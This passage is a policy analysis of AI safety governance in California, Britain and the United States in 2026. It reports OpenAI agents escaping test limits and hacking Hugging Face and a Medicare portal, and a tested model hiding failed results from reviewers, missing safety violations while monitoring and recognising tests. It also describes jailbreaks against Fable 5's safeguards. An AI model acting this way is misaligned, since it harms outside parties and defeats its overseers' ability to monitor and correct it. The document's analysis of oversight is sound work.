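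The working group and Casper and colleagues still disagree about marginal risk. The working group told policymakers to base their decisions on it. Casper and colleagues observe that forecasts of future models' marginal risk will always be partly speculative, and they quote a venture capitalist, Martin Casado, who wanted no new rules until the marginal risks were understood. Laws should target the dangers that AI adds, but requiring lawmakers to understand those dangers before they act can delay a law indefinitely, because each new model raises the question again.

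The burden of process rules is also in dispute. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers. The working group supported reporting but was more cautious. It cited an estimate that a federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, and it noted that companies in other industries often fail to report even when the law requires it. The trade associations objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Casper and colleagues' argument is good for the largest developers, which had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. It is weaker for smaller firms, though SB 53's revenue threshold partly addresses the burden on them.

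Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors, including Li, had ties to companies. The 2024 group restated its case with new co-authors in July 2025 and listed their company ties. It also suggested that governments agree in advance which policy would follow from which evidence, so that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on a response. This resembles the budget rule that made Danish officials use employment research. Both sides now want companies to disclose more, but neither has said how much evidence would justify a ban, a question that such an agreement would address.

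This makes the September cuts more important, because they fell heavily on the provisions that would have produced evidence. An auditor could have checked whether companies follow their published plans. Reports of stolen model weights and of models crossing danger thresholds would have warned the state before anyone was hurt. Whatever the opponents intended, the cuts left the state with less information for deciding whether it needs a stronger law.

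### The law in 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Attorney General enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Outsiders still cannot easily judge how well it works, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services is not required to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports, the technology department's advice on the law's definitions and a plan for CalCompute are due at the same time. Until then, the public can read the companies' own safety plans and transparency reports but has no official account of whether the companies follow them.

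The clearest effects so far are on New York and Illinois, whose frontier-model laws followed California's. California has also continued to seek expert advice, most recently for its November 2026 review.

The main threat to SB 53 is federal action. In July 2025, while the bill was in the Assembly, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Lima-Strong reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was talking to both houses of Congress about a federal standard. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force in late 2026.

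Congress could override SB 53. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have displaced the kinds of state rule that make up most of the law, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The company had said in its letter of support that it would prefer federal rules, and it has since promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would displace state rules.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. This spares companies duplicate paperwork without weakening the state's requirements, but it would not protect those requirements if Congress passed a weaker law and forbade states to go further.

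## The UK AI Security Institute: research inside government

The British government employs its own AI researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), whereas California's governor asked outside academics for a single report. AISI's researchers test the most capable models, often before release, and brief ministers on the results. The institute is a permanent form of the demand-driven route, since the government pays the researchers, shapes their priorities and is their most important reader.

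### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its stated aims were mostly to build British capability and encourage adoption of the technology. In June the government put Ian Hogarth in charge. He was a technology investor who had recently called for a slower race towards "God-like AI" in an essay for the Financial Times. By the autumn the taskforce was working mainly on the technology's risks. In November, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

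Hogarth's essay was supply-driven work, since it came out before the taskforce existed. It probably appeared too late to have prompted the £100 million in funding, but it helps to explain who spent the money and on what. Others were pushing in the same direction that spring, when the open letters on AI risk appeared and, in May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak.

The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website still lists it there, although the government closed that ministry in the summer of 2026. Responsibility for science moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from both that department and the Cabinet Office.

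In 2025 the institute's recruitment pages listed a budget of £66 million a year, several times what GovAI spends, and more than 100 technical staff. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for the institute.

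AI companies pay far more than the civil service, which makes recruitment difficult. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless credit the institute with bringing leading technical staff into government. The Civil Service Commission normally insists on open competition for government jobs, but it has supported urgent and specialist recruitment for the institute. Britain has therefore avoided the shortage of knowledgeable staff that undid the Rothschild rule.

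### Access by agreement

The institute has no legal right to access AI models. Leading companies promised at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI did so later that year.

The arrangement broke down in September 2026 because the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Narayan's announcement on 12 October that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

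The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by MPs, names three things that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government to have a legal power to obtain access, but notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give companies a reason to comply, but it could not overrule an American government that told them not to.

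The institute has a harder time influencing a company that disagrees with it. The company can release a model whatever the institute finds, much as Congress could pass any bill without consulting the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Flaws that companies fixed

The best-documented effects are on the companies' products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report for 2025–26, write that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Companies have confirmed some of this. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Around the same time, Anthropic said that work by British and American government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

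These cases meet nearly all of Carol Weiss's conditions for research that settles a decision. An engineer with the authority to change the product learns of a specific flaw while there is still time to fix it, and the company has no reason to keep it. But the decision is the company's, and it can make it without a minister ever hearing about it.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public summary of trends across its tests and covers two years of work. The institute's testers found a way past every system, but they needed longer to find universal (general-purpose) jailbreaks. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

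In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the institute worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. The 40-fold figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from that work. Companies have their own testers and commercial reasons to improve, and the institute was measuring safeguards it had also helped strengthen. The companies' accounts of particular fixes are better evidence of the institute's contribution than the trend is.

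Testing before release could do little about some of the worst incidents of 2026, because the companies still held the models involved. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent got into the portal of Australia's Medicare system. The MPs' report lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap, which a law covering only access before release would not close.

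### Advice that stays inside government

Second, the institute's work affects other parts of the state. The AI Security Institute has published work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. It also tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In October Narayan asked the institute, the NCSC and the culture and digital ministry to develop ways of containing AI agents that go wrong.

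He also announced that ministers would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. That fits the advice from the institute and the NCSC, but officials also had evidence from a separate government cyber centre, which had already run hackathons in which frontier AI found more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems. The institute may have helped officials see the technology's usefulness earlier than they otherwise would have, but a minister could fairly say that the hackathon results were reason enough.

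Until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both posts, Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute therefore hardly needed another channel to Downing Street. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she helped to shape the government's approach to advanced AI across the public sector, national security and economic growth. The interaction model favours close contact between researchers and officials, and Leung's two posts combined these roles. The drawback was that nobody stood between the adviser and the research to judge its quality. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

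Outsiders can't check much of this advice. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it can't publish all its methods and aims because its work is sensitive. Secrecy is reasonable for a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, but it means the public learns about the institute's influence in government mainly from ministers and the institute itself, who both benefit from showing that the institute is useful.

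### Law and the October plans

The institute has had the least visible effect on law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill containing such rules, and the institute still had no powers over companies.

Events in the summer and autumn put the government under pressure. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. They would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and the reduction of AI risks to essential services. The same month, the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers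 test frontier models (Daws, 2026).

The incidents are a more likely cause of the amendments than any study. MPs were already asking about them. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to Narayan on 4 September about the attack on Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The institute could explain the technical significance of such an incident to officials, which may have affected how they drafted the clauses, but the drafts and the advice behind them aren't public.

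An institute with a good reputation can also make it easier to postpone a law, because ministers can point to it as proof that Britain takes the risks seriously. Britain does have better information than most countries, but that information doesn't oblige companies to do anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply of 20 November to another parliamentary committee that wanted comprehensive AI legislation. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) had warned Narayan that Britain's regulatory framework had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI systems. AISI is better able to evaluate them than most regulators, but it doesn't have their powers.

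### The directors' letter of 29 November

On Monday 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He said he had received a letter from the institute the day before, and he read two passages aloud. The institute's two directors wrote the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

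The first passage, recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which they termed recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but qualified this with the words "though remain highly uncertain".

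The letter was blunter about the limits of current safety methods. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), it told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that today's techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The directors worried about two trends that make each other worse. AI systems might take over more of the work of developing AI, and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems.

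Faisal also reports the letter's evidence. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. These findings matter because developers increasingly rely on models to check other models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

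The institute could test how a model behaves, but it had to rely on what the companies chose to report about how quickly AI was taking over their own work. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody outside the companies had audited either figure.

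Others repeated the directors' message with less caution. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes to the letter the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the official transcript those words are Burnham's own comment, after the quotation ends. His office went further and called the situation a "dangerous tipping point". Burnham may be right that recursive self-improvement is close, but the directors had described it as highly uncertain.

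It isn't clear who first proposed the letter. The Prime Minister's Office says only that the letter briefed Burnham on the growing risks and that he asked the institute to publish it. The timing suggests that his staff at least expected it, because two of the institute's directors sent him the four pages on a Sunday, the day before he was due to speak on the subject. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, so his four principles are very unlikely to have originated with the letter.

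### What Burnham committed to

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement. People must be able to control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Developers should build AI for good purposes and keep it from bad actors. That afternoon, his office released a statement setting out his commitments, many of which the government had made before. That evening, it published a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

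| Commitment on 30 November | Position before that day |
|---|---|
| Agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | In September Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda |
| Set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | New |
| Have the institute publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December | New |
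| Offer the institute's expertise to other countries, and evaluations to companies | The institute already tested companies' models and shared its testing software abroad |
| Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and amend it to require a review of whether it should cover government services | The bill was before Parliament, and Narayan had promised other AI amendments |
| Spend £500 million on AI testing and cyber defence | Already in the Budget |
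| Publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December | Promised in October without a date |

When asked about an AI law, he didn't commit to one and indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the G20 leaders meet in November 2027, but he gave no timetable for a bill.

Britain's stated position changed, as did the government machinery for pursuing it. The Cabinet committee could outlast the publicity because a prime minister who chairs a committee has to keep reading about its subject. The letter is one of several plausible causes of these changes. On the Friday before the hearing, an attack that Burnham said had used AI tools hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the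 previous six months combined. Burnham had also spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

In the transcript that Byrne (2026) posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham says the intervention came from conversations with the laboratories, from the institute and from other leaders. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the MPs' report of 18 November, which had also called for independent verification and incident reporting. The two do overlap, but the MPs also wanted legal powers over access and the release of models, which Burnham did not adopt.

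Campaigners on the supply-driven route were also represented at the hearing. Alex Sobel, whose bill against superintelligence the government had declined to support, was one of the committee members present. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-writer of *AI 2027*, had given evidence to Byrne's committee in October. The prime minister was therefore hearing similar warnings from several sources. The institute's main contribution was probably authority, because Burnham could quote his own government's scientists, who had no product to sell or campaign to run.

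This use of the letter was partly symbolic, since it supported a position he had already prepared. If the institute's earlier briefings helped form that position, as Burnham says, that was also a conceptual use of research. Without the institute, he would probably still have made some statement about AI before taking over the G20 presidency, but he would have had to rely more on the companies' account of the danger.

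### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Days earlier Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

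Critics thought the government was dropping subjects that annoyed Washington and the industry. The timing and the partnership support this view, since the partnership made Anthropic a possible supplier to the government whose researchers tested its models. The government replied that the core work would continue. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore these risks. Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

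The letter of November 2026 largely supports the institute's defenders on catastrophic risk. It mainly concerned the loss of human control, which is clearly a safety problem, and it criticised the methods of the companies that give the institute access. The argument that the institute has been captured is stronger on the subjects it gave up, such as discrimination by AI systems. Discrimination does most of its harm after release, the stage on which companies publish the least research, and a minister rather than a researcher decided that the institute would not focus on it.

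The next change of remit could create a subtler conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry that tests and certifies AI systems, and the MPs also see such services as an export. But an institute that promoted British testing firms while judging whether their tests were adequate would have a reason to be lenient. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the role would go beyond the institute's present remit and need a deliberate political decision.

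### Officials who move to companies

People move between the institute, Downing Street and the AI companies. Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the government, and Sunak, who founded the institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The witness list for 13 October in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows how small this group is. Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, appeared for Anthropic, and an hour later Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser on AI, appeared for the institute.

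Onwurah's letter to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), took up the most contentious case, that of Matt Clifford. He had helped organise the Bletchley summit, later advised the prime minister on AI, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions.

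She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. The government does not appear to have published an answer. Narayan's letter of 23 September went to a different committee and dealt with regulation.

Clifford's post was at ARIA, not the institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the two bodies work together on ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. Under that plan, a body chaired by an Anthropic lobbyist would help choose research on how to check companies such as Anthropic. Even if he recused himself from every relevant decision, rival companies would have reason to doubt the results.

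None of this shows that anyone has distorted a finding. The government needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked at the companies that build the models. The more likely danger is that officials come to share the companies' view of which risks matter and which remedies are realistic. This is hard to test from Burnham's account of his sources, because the laboratories and the institute were telling him much the same thing, and they may agree because both have seen the same evidence.

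### Questions that ministers have not asked

AISI has more room than SAGE had to look beyond the questions ministers ask. It has permanent staff and its own laboratory access, and it runs experiments that ministers would be unlikely to think of requesting. In one, researchers put an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a staff member.

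The limits appear when a question moves from science to policy. The institute says its programme has changed in response to government priorities as well as developments in AI. According to DIGIT, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to make policy recommendations. The directors' letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) was published at the prime minister's request, and it appeared on the government's website ten minutes after his office's statement about it. No law entitles the institute to publish such a letter against a prime minister's wishes. If Burnham had wanted to play down the risk that week, the directors could still have warned him, but Parliament might not have known.

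Select committees offer a partial way round this. Byrne's committee could call de Zoete to give evidence and publish what he said, which gives the institute a second audience that ministers don't control. But he appeared beside the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant and another senior official, and civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers. The committee said, rightly, that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This also means that a warning from the institute has the most effect when ministers are already inclined to act on it, as Burnham was in November.

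## The US testing centre: when the commissioner controls publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute to pause its public reports on AI models. Like the British institute, the American centre does research that the government commissions, and the government decides what its staff may publish. That month the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, issued an order that took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. The centre ran tests in both cases, but its results seem to have had little to do with the first decision, and it is unclear how much they influenced the second.

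### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for making the test results public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

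In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his promise that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its work changed less than its name. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats that sentence with "AI" changed to "SI".

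The renamed body continued safety testing, though many people had expected it to stop. In May 2026 it expanded its testing agreements with companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the body's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

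The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress, and in 2026 it also had $5 million, half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. No law sets out the centre's duties, and neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked for Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hostility to Anthropic is a likelier explanation for the removal than concern about a former researcher judging his old company's products. That concern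 is reasonable, but it would also apply to Christiano and OpenAI's products, and he kept his job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

### An executive order that does not name the centre

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified tests of models' hacking abilities that may one day replace compute as the federal trigger. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give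 the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence.

The executive order never mentions the centre. The three lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. A draft from May had left the Commerce Secretary out, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The same draft would have allowed the government 90 days with a model.

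There was a case for giving the NSA the lead, because it knows more about cyber-attacks than any other part of the government and the centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The choices of CISA and the Treasury are harder to defend. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

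That complaint comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The Journal also reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The centre could still test models and share its results inside the government. The reported reason was a growing fear that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons.

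### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On the day of that report, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding software flaws before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American and British governments and private testers worked with the company before launch and together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak.

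Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's attempts to reproduce this with older and weaker models, including some from its competitors. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and outsiders could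 not compare its account with the government's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order.

The centre appears to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall had reportedly briefed others or been briefed himself on what it could do. Neither the test nor the briefing seems to have decided the outcome. Transformer describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser by then. Politico listed seven officials in the first discussions, and Fall was not among them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday, after the models had been shut down.

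The ban lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. In the letter ending the ban, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) saw for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring it back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

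The centre may have had more influence on the models' return than on the original order. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would have helped anyone arguing for the models' return, though Transformer credits pressure from Bessent and Wiles. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the original order, because the government had found the old safeguards inadequate. Anthropic does not say when the centre tested the old safeguards, so it is unclear whether officials ignored this finding in June or did not yet have it.

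The pause on publication left a company to decide which of the centre's findings became public. The public knows what the centre concluded only because Anthropic, the company it was testing, chose to disclose it. Anthropic would have had much less reason to do so if the centre had found the safeguards weak.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices, Cairncross's office and Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

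On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The centre then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would have access on 9 July.

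Accounts differ on who made that decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official says that "No such permission is required or granted" and cites the order's ban on mandatory licensing. The official was right about the law, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI is unlikely to have felt free to refuse.

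This case comes closer to instrumental use than the other. The tests took place between the limited release and the full one. OpenAI had said that the government supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad result could have delayed the launch. But there is no public sign that the tests changed the model or the release date, since OpenAI had already been hoping for a broad release within weeks. Without the centre, the White House would probably have asked another agency, most likely the NSA, to test the model.

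### Why the findings counted for little

Transformer's explanation is that the centre has the expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. As evidence, it compares the documents that companies publish alongside their models. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Companies decide what to include, so American testers may have reported flaws that the documents don't credit to them. But Anthropic thanked both governments' testers in 2025, so the American centre's absence in 2026 still gives Transformer's explanation some support.

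Nobody had agreed beforehand what a given test result should lead to, either. All the parties to the Fable dispute accepted that a jailbreak existed, but they disagreed about whether it was serious enough to justify withdrawing a product, and they had no agreed scale for judging its severity. The Danish employment ministry's research mattered because officials had settled in advance how to weigh it. The centre had no such rule, so even a perfect test would not have settled what Lutnick should do.

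Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The four criteria look sensible, but companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products. NIST exists largely to write standards and is the natural body to write this one.

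The centre's small budget also makes it dependent on the companies it tests. In its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised to have staff work alongside government evaluators and to supply a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This help is useful because the companies' engineers understand the models best. But an agency that runs its tests on the companies' computers, alongside their engineers, would find it awkward to quarrel with them. Britain's institute also depends on companies for access, but it can pay for more of its own work.

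### What the centre still publishes

The centre has continued to publish some work, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST lists among its news the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. On 24 November the centre published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February.

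Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has also published work done with the centre. In October it released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models averaged about 50% accuracy on it, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as risky usually answered it anyway. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that decisions about the results belonged to the government.

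The centre still publishes advice on how to test models and its findings on Chinese models, but it has stopped publishing its own reports on American ones. That is what one would expect if the administration wanted to publicise only results that made American industry look good, and Lutnick had used the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek for that purpose.

A better justification for secrecy is that American models are the most capable, so a detailed account of what they can do in a cyber-attack, and of where their safeguards fail, could help an attacker. Anybody can already download and probe a Chinese open-weight model, so a public report on one reveals less. That is a good reason to withhold methods and specific weaknesses, but not to withhold everything, because the centre could say whether a model passed without explaining how to break it. Britain's institute works with equally sensitive material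 and still published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar case in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and accepted that foreign adversaries were a real danger, but he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public reports had warned American businesses off unsafe Chinese models. He emphasised competition with China more than holding American companies to account, and that approach may have been more persuasive to this administration.

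Members of Congress asked about the missing reports again in August. The administration has been no more open about the wider testing system. It agreed in September to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, but Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

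### Moving closer to the White House

In April Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help him manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that an official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

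Critics fear that the White House could now soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would act in the public's interest. Others think being close to the White House could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

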